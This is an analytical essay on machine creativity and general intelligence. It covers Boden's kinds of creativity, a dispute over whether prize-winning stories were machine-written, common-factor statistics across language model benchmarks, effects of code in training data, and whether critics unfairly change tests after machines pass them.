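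But the reader would do the same for a sentence by a human writer. Blind comparison controls for the ELIZA effect to some extent, because readers bring the same memories and goodwill to both passages. The effect can explain a preference for the machine only if readers give its prose more of this help, for example because it is vaguer. That might be true of some passages, but it fits less well with the experts' written reasons, in which they often pointed to particular images and sentences and explained what these contributed.

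### Which kind of creativity?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a good metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style, such as a good new sonnet that follows the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style to allow writing that was impossible before, as poets did when they gave up regular metre for free verse.

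Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who thinks of a proof that Euclid already knew has been creative only in the first sense. This distinction is hard to apply to a model, because we rarely know whether an idea was in its training data.

Models have clearly shown combinational creativity. They can produce unlikely mixtures on request, such as a Beatles song in the style of Webern. But some of the credit belongs to the person who thought of the mixture. Combinations that a model chooses itself are better evidence of its creativity, and there the tendency of models to repeat themselves counts against them.

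The fine-tuned passages are good evidence of exploratory creativity. The instructions specified what happened in each passage, but the models had to write new sentences that the author might have written, and expert readers thought they did this better than trained writers. This also answers Lovelace's objection in its original form, since no one told the models which sentences to write.

None of these studies shows transformational creativity. The comparison of styles could not have shown it, because a passage that broke Robinson's rules brilliantly would have lost to one that followed them.

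In an essay for the New Statesman, the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi gives two reasons to expect that great literature will be hard for machines to write. The first is that there are few masterpieces to learn from and no automatic way to recognise a new one. The second is that each masterpiece is a surprise, and the way developers train models works against surprising results. He concludes that literature has not yet had its "Deep Blue" moment, a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

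The first reason seems stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games, then improved by playing against itself, and each of those games had a result. In 2016 it played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. A machine can depart from human examples if its training includes a signal of which departures are good, but developers have no such signal for fiction.

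Transformational creativity in a machine would be strong evidence of intelligence, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Very few novelists have changed the rules of the novel, and we don't doubt the intelligence of the rest. Chen and colleagues leave revolutionary scientific discovery out of their requirements for the same reason.

### A prize dispute about who wrote what

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, chosen from 7,806 entries. Qureshi and other readers soon alleged that a machine had written the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The AI-text detector Pangram rated the story as entirely machine-written.

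Nazir denies the allegation. He says a chronic health condition makes it difficult to work at a desk for long, so he dictates nearly everything to his phone and then edits it lightly (The Indian Express, *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’*, 2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, discussed the writing process with all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories (The Indian Express, *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*, 2026). Nazir later won the overall prize.

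The Foundation found that people wrote the stories, so the dispute is evidence of how readers judge authorship rather than of what machines can write. Qureshi wrote that he was certain within a few sentences that a machine was the author, citing contrasts of the form "not X, but Y" and similes that make little sense on reflection. But people wrote that way before language models existed, and models learned these habits from their writing.

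Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes James O'Sullivan, who says that readers can no longer reliably tell by reading alone whether a person wrote a piece of prose, and that formulaic human fiction has won prizes before. It also quotes Lina Abushouk, who argues that the formulas for "authentic" postcolonial prose are so well established that a model can reproduce them convincingly. If both are right, a reader who notices a formula still cannot tell whether a person or a machine followed it.

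Detection software does not resolve this. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the 150 human-written passages, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 156 of the 7,806 entries to a prize if people had written them all. The rate could be higher for kinds of English that the study's writers did not use. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, says that such tools are biased against people who speak "non-standard" English. Pangram also missed 97% of the passages from fine-tuned models, so a text it does not flag may still be machine-written.

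A similar case followed in the autumn. Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that had won the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. He denied using AI. The organisers cleared him after interviews and an analysis of the data stored with his drafts (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

Both prizes relied on evidence of how the author had worked, because the finished text was not enough. Researchers who compare human and machine stories need the same kind of evidence for the human ones. If machines wrote some of the "human" stories, researchers could find little difference between the two groups even if real human stories were much better.

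### A harder contest

A better test would keep Bringsjord's rules but set a higher standard. Established novelists and current models would receive opening sentences written after the models finished training. Neither group would be given an author to imitate or a plot to follow, and nobody would edit the models' stories or choose among them. The novelists would write under supervision or keep a record of their drafts.

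Some of the works should be long. A writer can suggest a character's past in 400 words without deciding what happened, but over 300 pages, an event in the second chapter has to matter in the twentieth, and even generous readers would struggle to explain away an ending that contradicts the beginning. Failures at this length would still need careful interpretation, since a model might lose track of a long text because it lacks memory rather than imagination.

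Each judge should also read many works by the same writer or machine. If one in five of a model's stories ends with the same kind of revelation, a judge can't notice the habit from one story but has about a 62% chance of seeing that ending at least twice in ten. The researchers could have some judges rate a story on its own and others rate it after reading nine more from the same source. If the extra reading lowered the model's ratings much more than those of individual novelists, the model's range would be narrower than theirs, however well it did in single comparisons.

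The researchers could then question the writers, as Turing's examiner questioned the machine about its sonnet. They might ask a writer to change one fact, such as making the sister aware of the debt from the start, and revise the story to fit. A writer who understands the story will see that a quarrel in the middle no longer makes sense but a scene at the station can stay. Editors could count the remaining contradictions, and would probably agree about those more often than about whether a sentence is beautiful.

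## Does skill at code and text come with other abilities?

We expect a person who writes good programs to be fairly good at other mental tasks too, and tests of large numbers of people partly support this. The chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess. Language models clearly have many abilities, but it is harder to tell whether these are related, as a person's seem to be, or whether developers trained each one separately.

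### How much one skill reveals about a person

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that psychologists give $K$ tests to many people, and that every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. A single number for each person, the common factor, can then account for this share of the differences in scores:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, a single number can capture 46% of the differences in people's scores. If the tests are unrelated, it can capture only 10%, the equivalent of one test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual figure for people.

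The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a common factor can come from overlap between tests as well as from a single ability. If a mind had 100 small, independent abilities and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 abilities and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Across ten such tests, a common factor would account for 55% of the variance. These results would look much like real ones, even though the mind has no general ability. Krakauer therefore separates the statistic, which nearly everyone accepts, from the claim that one underlying capacity causes it. Whatever causes the correlation, we can infer one skill from another if it is high enough.

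Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined earlier studies and found a rather low correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. We should expect a player who is better at chess than about 98% of a group to reason better than about 68% of it. The correlation was 0.32 in young players but only 0.11 in adults. It was also lower among ranked players, perhaps partly because people who reason badly seldom reach a ranking. So even in people, chess skill is much weaker evidence of general ability than Newell, Shaw and Simon supposed in 1958.

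General ability is probably linked more strongly to learning to program than to skill at chess. Prat and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, taught Python to about three dozen adults. Fluid reasoning and working memory together explained 34% of the differences in how well they learned, language aptitude another 17%, and skill with numbers only 2%. In chess, reasoning explains about 6% of the differences in skill. The Python sample was small, and the study measured people in their first hours of programming, when general ability probably matters most.

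### The common factor among language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models. Krakauer used five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short programming exercises. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten common benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creative work, including stories.

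| Study | Models | Tests or areas | Share of the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies calculated these shares in slightly different ways, and a short list of tests gives a higher share than a long one when the correlation between tests is the same. Still, all four shares are above the usual range for people. On these tests, models' abilities are more strongly correlated than people's.

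Creative work seems to fit the pattern. In *AGC-Bench*, models that did well in one area mostly did well in the others, and this was still true after the researchers allowed for differences in fluid reasoning. Leaving out stories hardly changed the result. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, looked at rankings from LM Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They report how closely the ranking for creative writing matches the others:

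| Creative-writing ranking compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall ranking | 0.94 |
| Following instructions | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 |
| Coding | 0.63 |

The correlation of 0.94 is weak evidence that writing is closely tied to other abilities, because the overall ranking includes votes on creative writing and the same website's users judged both. The correlation of 0.63 with coding is more informative; a model's rank in coding gives a useful but rough idea of its rank in writing. The significance levels reported with these figures imply a sample of only about 18 models, so the true correlations could be quite different. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have separated creativity from general capability, and they doubt that anyone could do so cleanly, since creative work has to be good as well as new.

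Among Krakauer's tests, programming scores correlate most strongly with school arithmetic scores. After he adjusted for the models' release dates, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. In another comparison, scores on programming exercises and a hard test of general knowledge were practically unrelated (0.04). That figure may come from very few models, because Krakauer accepted comparisons with as few as five.

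### Bigger models and richer laboratories

If we tested children aged four to fourteen on vocabulary and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, not because learning words makes children jump further. Language models' scores on different tasks could correlate for a similar reason. Later models are usually larger, train on more data and come from developers with more money. These advantages could raise all the scores together even if learning to code never helped a model with anything else.

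Krakauer tested part of this explanation by estimating how fast each score rises with release date and subtracting that trend. The common factor fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar correction for model size, measured by the number of adjustable parameters. This Oxford thesis covers 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects, and naming a shape from the code that draws it. The average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after the correction.

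Release date and size therefore explain some of the common factor but leave much of it unexplained. The rest is not necessarily general ability, because developers can improve models in ways that neither measure captures. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in how much text they trained on, how good that text was, and how much their developers trained them on problems like those in the tests.

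The models are also less independent than people who take a test. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping text and that developers improve them with known benchmarks in mind. The 4,395 models in Kearns's data share only 64 architectures (basic designs). A psychologist who tested thousands of people from 64 families would learn much less than from testing the same number of unrelated people.

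Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor in such studies a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the puzzles had in common. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and adjusts for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of a test, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Keeping the adjustment but leaving out size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so the adjustment seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared. Size explained a little under half of the differences between models on the original factor, which is a lot, but not enough to make the two interchangeable.

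Even if size fully explained why models' benchmark scores rise together, that might not rule out general ability. Nobody thinks general intelligence in people is an illusion because some biological difference might cause it. If a larger model learned more from the same text, including about tasks it had rarely encountered, size would be a cause of general ability. But a larger training budget may only give a model more practice on each task that benchmarks test. Scores would rise together in both cases, so the common factor hardly helps us choose between these explanations.

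Krakauer's figures also suggest that the common factor may have weakened. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models, from the period when developers began training models to reason at length. He suggests that models are becoming specialised, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Correlations also fall when most models score close to the maximum, because the test can no longer separate them.

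### Adding code to the training

Researchers can test whether one skill helps another by training two models that differ only in how much code is in their training data, then testing both on a task other than coding. Any difference in the results then can't be due to size, budget or release date.

In an early study, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), Ma and colleagues added code during pre-training, during a later stage in which the model learns to follow instructions, or during both, then tested the models on six reasoning tasks from five domains. Adding code during pre-training improved reasoning in general, with almost no harm to other tasks. Adding it in the later stage mostly helped with particular tasks. This may be because pre-training forms broad habits that the later stage only directs. The models were very small by current standards.

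Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, ran a larger set of experiments at the company Cohere. Compared with training on text alone, training on mixtures that included code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, world knowledge by up to 4.2%, and programming twelvefold. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50 to about 54. The models' answers to open-ended requests also did somewhat better in comparisons. Some of the benefit clearly transferred to other abilities, but those gains were tiny compared with the gain in programming.

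Training on code can also make a model worse at some tasks. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen tested both adding code to the ordinary text and replacing some of the text with code, so that the total stayed the same. More code helped with arithmetic and with tasks that require a strictly structured answer, such as translating a sentence into a formal notation. It could harm performance on tests of grammar, word formation and knowledge of the world. Some harm is unsurprising when code replaces text, since a model can't learn facts from text it wasn't trained on. But if learning to program made a model better at thinking in general, we might have hoped for gains on grammar too.

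It is also unclear what models learn from code. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs whose structure or meaning they had deliberately damaged. Damage to the structure lowered performance more, especially in mathematics and programming. Code with misleading content was still useful if it kept its regular appearance. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from practice with orderly, nested text rather than from understanding what programs do. The ability to follow such structure would be useful in several fields, but it is much narrower than general intelligence.

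Transfer between skills is limited in people as well. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The cognitive benefits of learning computer programming*, combined 105 studies, many of them with schoolchildren. Learning to program improved closely related skills by about 0.75 standard deviations and more distant ones, such as mathematics and reasoning, by about 0.47. We usually credit people with general intelligence because they can learn other tasks, often quickly, when they have to, not because practice at one task improves the rest. Weak transfer from code is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks general ability. The presence of some transfer is better evidence that a model is not a collection of completely separate machines, each with its own task.

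We also learn little about fiction from these experiments. A comparable test for fiction could train two otherwise identical models, one with novels and one without, and compare them on tasks such as predicting what someone in an unfamiliar situation will believe. If a model learns about people from stories, and not only about sentences, the one trained on novels should do better.

### Where the abilities come apart

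Scores on two tasks can be highly correlated across models even if every model is much worse at one task than the other. Suppose every model scores 40 points lower on maps than on poems. The models that are better at poems could still be better at maps, and the correlation could be perfect.

In the interview that Dubach summarises, Karpathy gives an example of such a gap. He says Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could rework a 100,000-line program or find unknown security flaws, yet advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. A person would see at once that the car has to go too. Karpathy explains the contrast with his usual predictor of a model's ability at a task, which is whether a machine can check the results and so let the model practise. He also attributes the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to what OpenAI chose to include in the training.

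One silly answer proves little, because people also fail trick questions, often when the question resembles an easier one. The answer to most questions about whether to walk 50 metres is "yes". The example matters more if models often make this kind of mistake wherever they have had little practice, because skill at programming would then be a poor guide to how a model handles an errand.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically by giving ten models tests that psychologists use to study particular mental abilities. In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which, once found, moves to a box that has not held it before. The player tries to find all the tokens without opening boxes that cannot contain one. The score is the proportion of tokens found, reduced for each avoidable mistake, so perfect play scores 1.

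On a hard version with pictures, 11 people averaged 0.88 from memory, and they made hardly any mistakes when they had a written record of their moves. Several models scored near zero even with the full record. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 on one picture version when the researchers added text that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easier version, but its results varied greatly over three identical runs. People mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, while the models had trouble using information they had been given.

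The gap between words and pictures also appeared in a set of abstract puzzles that ask which item completes a pattern. People do better with shapes (81% correct in an earlier study) than with strings of symbols (about 44%, among nine people), while the models did better with symbols. On the text tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range.

Even so, the common factor remained. Models' average scores on the new tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their averages on standard benchmarks. The exception was the picture version of the pattern puzzles, where the correlation was close to zero (0.09). Both figures are uncertain because there were so few models. Most of these models date from 2025, so their successors may have closed some of the gaps, but the experiment illustrates how a strong common factor can exist alongside very uneven abilities.

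Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, found a quality that does not rise with the others at all. They had each model propose ten possible next steps for a story or a practical problem, grouped the proposals by meaning, and calculated

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model's next step belongs to group $i$. If every proposal amounts to the same idea, $H$ is 0. If they fall into five equally likely ideas, it is about 1.6. Within two families of models, Llama and Vicuna, this variety stayed about the same or fell as the models became larger or newer. However, variety is partly a matter of settings. Users can raise it by making the model choose its words more randomly, which doesn't make the model any cleverer. The result therefore counts against the idea that everything improves together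 more than against the idea of a general ability.

A gap between skills matters most when a single job requires both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

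People who can build and run experiments usually have some sense of which ones are worth running, because they tend to learn both in the same laboratory. The agents could build and run experiments but didn't have enough sense of which ones were worth running. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and a strong human programmer who had never done research might also fail. The original authors had probably thought about their questions for much longer than anyone new to them. But the cases fit Karpathy's explanation well, since a program can check whether an experiment runs but not whether it answers an interesting question.

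### One general ability or many trained ones?

Even a very uneven language model differs from Deep Blue, which had no skill besides chess that could lag behind or benefit from it. In language models, training on code has improved at least some other skills. A closer comparison is a box of thousands of Deep Blues, each with its own skill, but it is still hard to explain why training on code would improve reasoning in such a box unless the machines shared some parts.

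Thomson's imaginary mind fits the evidence so far better. A model could have many modest abilities, such as following nested structure or keeping track of which object has which property, and combine different ones for different tasks. A model that is good at one task would then tend to be good at others that use many of the same abilities, as with programming and school arithmetic. Tasks that use different abilities, such as reading a picture of a grid, could remain difficult however well the model programs. Some people would call a large and flexible enough set of these abilities general intelligence, while others would also require something that coordinates the abilities and can add to them.

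We can separate two simpler possibilities by what they predict.

| What researchers could measure | If one general ability does most of the work | If separately trained skills do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on kinds of task that nobody has trained models for | Standard benchmarks predict them well | Standard benchmarks predict them badly |
| Speed of learning several unrelated new tasks | A model that is quick at one is quick at the others | Speed at one says little about the others |
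| The effect of correcting one mistake, such as the car-wash answer | Other errands with an unstated requirement improve too | Only near copies of the question improve |
| Large gaps between abilities | Gaps shrink as models improve, even without special training | Gaps close only where developers add practice |

The second row comes closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is relevant to it, but those tasks are all games of one general type. A stronger test would use new tasks that have little else in common. Researchers could invent a programming language, a card game, customs for a fictional village where a story must be set, and a way of organising a warehouse. Each model would get the same short explanation of each task, then feedback after every attempt.

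The researchers should choose models of similar size and age, because otherwise a common factor could merely reflect the difference between old, small models and new, large ones. Better still, they could train the models themselves, giving each the same amount of text but a different emphasis, such as code, fiction or mathematics. If the code specialist learned the warehouse and the customs of the village as quickly as the others did, its emphasis on code would have reduced its general ability very little. If each model learned quickly only on the task closest to its training, that would be evidence that the skills are separate.

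At least a hundred people should do the same tasks. People's abilities are uneven too, and it is not unusual for a novelist to be unable to organise a warehouse. We need their results as a standard for how large a gap is compatible with general intelligence. The researchers would need to know whether the gap between best and worst tasks is larger for a model than for a typical person, and whether more practice closes it as fast for the model as for the person.

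## Is it fair to change the test after a machine passes it?

An experiment like this one will settle little if anyone who dislikes the result can ask for a different test. People sometimes replace a test that a machine has passed because they have learned that it was easier than they thought, which is a good reason, but sometimes they do it to avoid changing their minds.

### Shannon's dilemma and the AI effect

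In 1950 Shannon predicted that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit "the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their concept of thinking further. According to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, Turing predicted the same year that in fifty years the public would have no qualms about calling what computers do "thinking". Yet when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, many people decided that chess didn't require thinking after all.

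Critics had responded to earlier machines in the same way, a tendency known as the AI effect. Daring Fireball (2016) quotes a remark, usually credited to the historian Pamela McCorduck, that whenever a computer did something new, such as play good checkers, critics said, "That's not thinking". Packt's *Always one step ahead* gives the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a machine does something, they call it just computation.

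Part of the AI effect is just relabeling. Packt's example is A*, which video games use to find paths. It was a new AI technique in the 1960s and is now an ordinary search algorithm. Programmers can relabel A* without changing their minds about what intelligence is. The more serious criticism is that people call a task a sign of intelligence, then stop counting it once a machine can do it.

Chen and colleagues accuse their critics of changing the test. They call a hypothesis "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" if its supporters revise it after each success and always predict failure just beyond that success. The April 2024 blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* gives examples. After Deep Blue's victory, people said that chess was just a game with well-defined rules. When IBM's Watson beat the champion of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, they dismissed the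 win as a parlour trick.

### When a pass stops counting

A test usually stands in for something we care about. Suppose a teacher asks a child to read a page aloud, then discovers that he knows it by heart from hearing it so often. She can fairly choose another page, because she still wants to know whether he can read and has learned that the first page was a poor way to find out.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, defends sceptics. He says that what some people call moving the goalposts is a tacit recognition that a machine can solve a problem without using general intelligence. He compares this to finding that cookies are missing, which doesn't show who took them.

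The chess case can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that in 1958 we think there is a 10% chance that the machine that eventually beats the world champion will have general intelligence. We also think that a machine with general intelligence would have a 50% chance of winning a match against him, and a machine without it a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10. If the machine wins, our odds go from 1 to 9 to

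$$\frac{1}{9}\times 10=\frac{10}{9}$$

which is a probability of about 53%.

Then we learn that searching through possible moves is enough to win. A machine without general intelligence now seems about as likely to win as one with it.

| What we know | Chance of winning with general intelligence | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine won | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
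| Search is enough to win | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |

Our belief returns to 10%, and this change is fair. We learned how a machine without general intelligence could play chess, so we revised our estimate of how hard chess is for such a machine. Our belief that Deep Blue itself has general intelligence should fall much further, because we also know that it could do nothing but play chess.

This defence requires a specific discovery about how the machine passed the test. In chess, engineers could describe the search procedure and show that it worked. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it could point to models that recited the published fixes. A critic who says only that there must be some trick has given us no reason to change the 5%.

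We can also use these numbers to see when it is unfair to dismiss a result. If a win would raise our belief from 10% to 53%, a loss has to lower it, here to about 5.5%. The average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 10%. So someone who counts a machine's losses as evidence against its intelligence has to count a win as evidence for it. If they later learn that the test was poor, they have to stop counting the losses too.

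The computer scientist Ernest Davis seems to break this rule. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be too bored with chess to play. After Kasparov beat an early Deep Blue in 1996, Davis accepted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this was wrong, because a very narrow program could already beat almost anyone. But he thought Kasparov's victory proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses, which took a power of abstraction that Deep Blue lacked. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program won. Abstraction may well be as valuable as he says, but if Kasparov's win in 1996 was evidence for that, his loss in 1997 was some evidence against it.

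### Why passes on related tests do not multiply

When a language model passes five professional and academic exams, the results are not independent evidence of general intelligence, because published text covers the material for all five. Suppose a machine with general intelligence would certainly pass them, while a machine without it has a 10% chance of having absorbed enough text to pass all five and otherwise fails all five. If we start with a 10% belief that the model has general intelligence, the first pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises that belief to 53%. The other four add nothing, because any machine that passes the first exam will pass the rest, whether or not it has general intelligence. If we treated the passes as independent and multiplied their ratios, our belief would rise to 99.99%. Real exams overlap less completely, so a second pass usually adds something, but much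 less than it would if the results were independent.

A different kind of test can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose we set a task for which absorbed text is little help, such as programming in a language invented last week. A machine that relies on absorbed text has a 10% chance of passing, and a machine with general intelligence is again certain to pass. A pass raises our belief that the machine has general intelligence from 53% to 92%. People who think the model is intelligent should therefore welcome a change of test if the new one rules out the most plausible alternative explanation.

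Failures can also share a cause. If a model gives silly answers to ten trick questions of the same type, a sceptic has found roughly one weakness, not ten.

### What people predicted

The AI effect describes how a crowd behaves. The people who thought in 1958 that chess was at the core of human intellect may not be the people who dismissed it in 1997. To show that someone has changed the test, we need to know what that person said earlier.

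Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Herbert Simon's chess forecast, and American Heritage (2001) reports later forecasts by Simon and Minsky. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of that period. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) divided intelligent activities into four types and argued that computers could handle only two of them, neither of which included chess.

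| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | Deep Blue beat the champion thirty years after the deadline |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant progress on activities such as chess must await "computers of an entirely different sort" | Deep Blue was a digital computer |
| Simon, 1960s | By 1985 machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | Wrong |
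| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | In 1982 Minsky called it one of the hardest problems in science |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Programs that can beat anyone at chess "will be programs of general intelligence" | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| Bringsjord, 1998 | First-rate storytelling will "always be the sole province of human masters" | Undecided, but machines have come closer than he expected |
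| ARC Prize, 2026 | People will keep needing fewer moves than machines in its games | Within months, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many as the human standard |

Enthusiasts expected machines to succeed decades earlier than they did, while some sceptics expected them to fail at things they later did. Hofstadter instead misjudged what success at chess would require. If he had been right, a machine beating everyone at chess would have been strong evidence of intelligence.

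Simon did not think he had been wrong. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where the chess forecast had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that a computer would become good enough to beat the champion, but it took four times as long as he had said, and hardly any forecast of success can fail if we ignore its deadline.

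The case of Dreyfus shows why exact wording matters. A press report said he had claimed that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, but Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found he had written only that one early program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. On live television the day after Deep Blue's victory, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said it was time for sceptics "to start moving the goal posts" and claimed that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had always thought computers could, in principle, play at world-champion level.

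Martin and Williams find that both men were partly right. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which would include chess. But he also listed chess among "uncomputable games", because searching every line of play was impossible in practice and he thought nobody could put an expert's sense of a promising move into rules. Deep Blue avoided part of this difficulty by consulting 700,000 past games by grandmasters, which let it draw on their judgement even though nobody had written that judgement down as rules.

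Hofstadter warned in 1979 that his opinions might change as AI developed, and they did. In a 2023 interview, he said that the progress of neural networks had shaken some of his most basic beliefs, and that he feared machines would soon surpass people. Whether or not his new opinion is correct, he treated the machines' success as evidence against his old one.

Some sceptics' lists mix tests that machines have since passed with tests that they have not. The April 2024 blog post reviews a list that a writer named Toews published in a magazine in 2021. Toews wrote that the most advanced AI struggled to say what a man had eaten if he ordered a steak in a restaurant and left a big tip. By 2024, GPT-4 got most such questions right. But Toews had also complained that AI systems did not learn continuously, and in 2024 ChatGPT still needed further training to retain anything long term, so a sceptic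 who raised that objection then was not changing the test. The post's author doubts that even a model that could do everything on the list would convince Toews, and if that is right, the list left out his real reasons.

### Telling learning from evasion

The record suggests a rule for anyone who wants to discount a machine's success or excuse its failure:

1. Say in advance what result would change your mind, and by when if you are making a forecast.
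2. Give a reason that would apply equally to a person.
3. Accept the result, unless someone discovers specifically how the machine passed without the ability you were testing for, or why it failed despite having it.

An objection to a machine's result should be one we would also apply to a person. If the machine had seen the answers, we can fairly discount its result, as we would a student's. But it isn't fair to object that it learned to program from other people's programs, since human programmers do the same. We can still take account of real differences between people and machines, for example by giving both a task on which wide reading is little help.

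Shannon's objection to chess machines met the first two conditions. He wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the chief weakness of such a machine would be that it "will not learn by its mistakes", and we would have the same doubt about a person who never learned from them. Someone who made this objection to Deep Blue in 1997 was using a test that was 47 years old. The same person would later have had to accept that AlphaZero passed it, because AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. They could still deny that AlphaZero had general intelligence if they had also asked for breadth beforehand.

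ARC Prize followed every part of the rule with its games. It set a human standard before any machine did well, counted moves the same way for people and machines, and accepted the result.

### Applying the rule to both sides

Roitblat, a sceptic, does make a checkable forecast, that current models could not solve an "insight problem" to which nobody knows the answer. Solving an insight problem requires finding a new way to look at the question, and until then no step brings the answer visibly closer.

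Roitblat's example is a draughtboard with two opposite corners missing, both of them red. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. A machine could try millions of arrangements, but counting the colours is enough to show that they can't. Each domino must cover one red square and one black one, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black. Roitblat thinks that models can report this solution because people have published it.

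His forecast would be better if he named some unsolved problems he would accept as tests and gave a date. People already use machines on open mathematical problems, so there are cases to check, though someone would have to show that a solution required this kind of insight.

Roitblat's broader argument meets the second condition less well. He lists what people contribute to a model's success, including its training data, the number of layers in its network and the choice of problems. He compares the model to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet. But people don't design their own brains either, and students learn from books other people wrote and solve problems teachers chose. Roitblat could keep the part about choosing and framing problems, because we expect that of people in many jobs.

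On the third condition, he holds that no set of benchmarks can demonstrate general intelligence, because success on a benchmark never shows what caused it. If he applied this to insight problems too, solving one would not count as evidence either, and his forecast would test nothing he cares about. But he also calls for carefully designed experiments to find out whether an ability is general. To follow the rule, he would have to say which results would raise his estimate.

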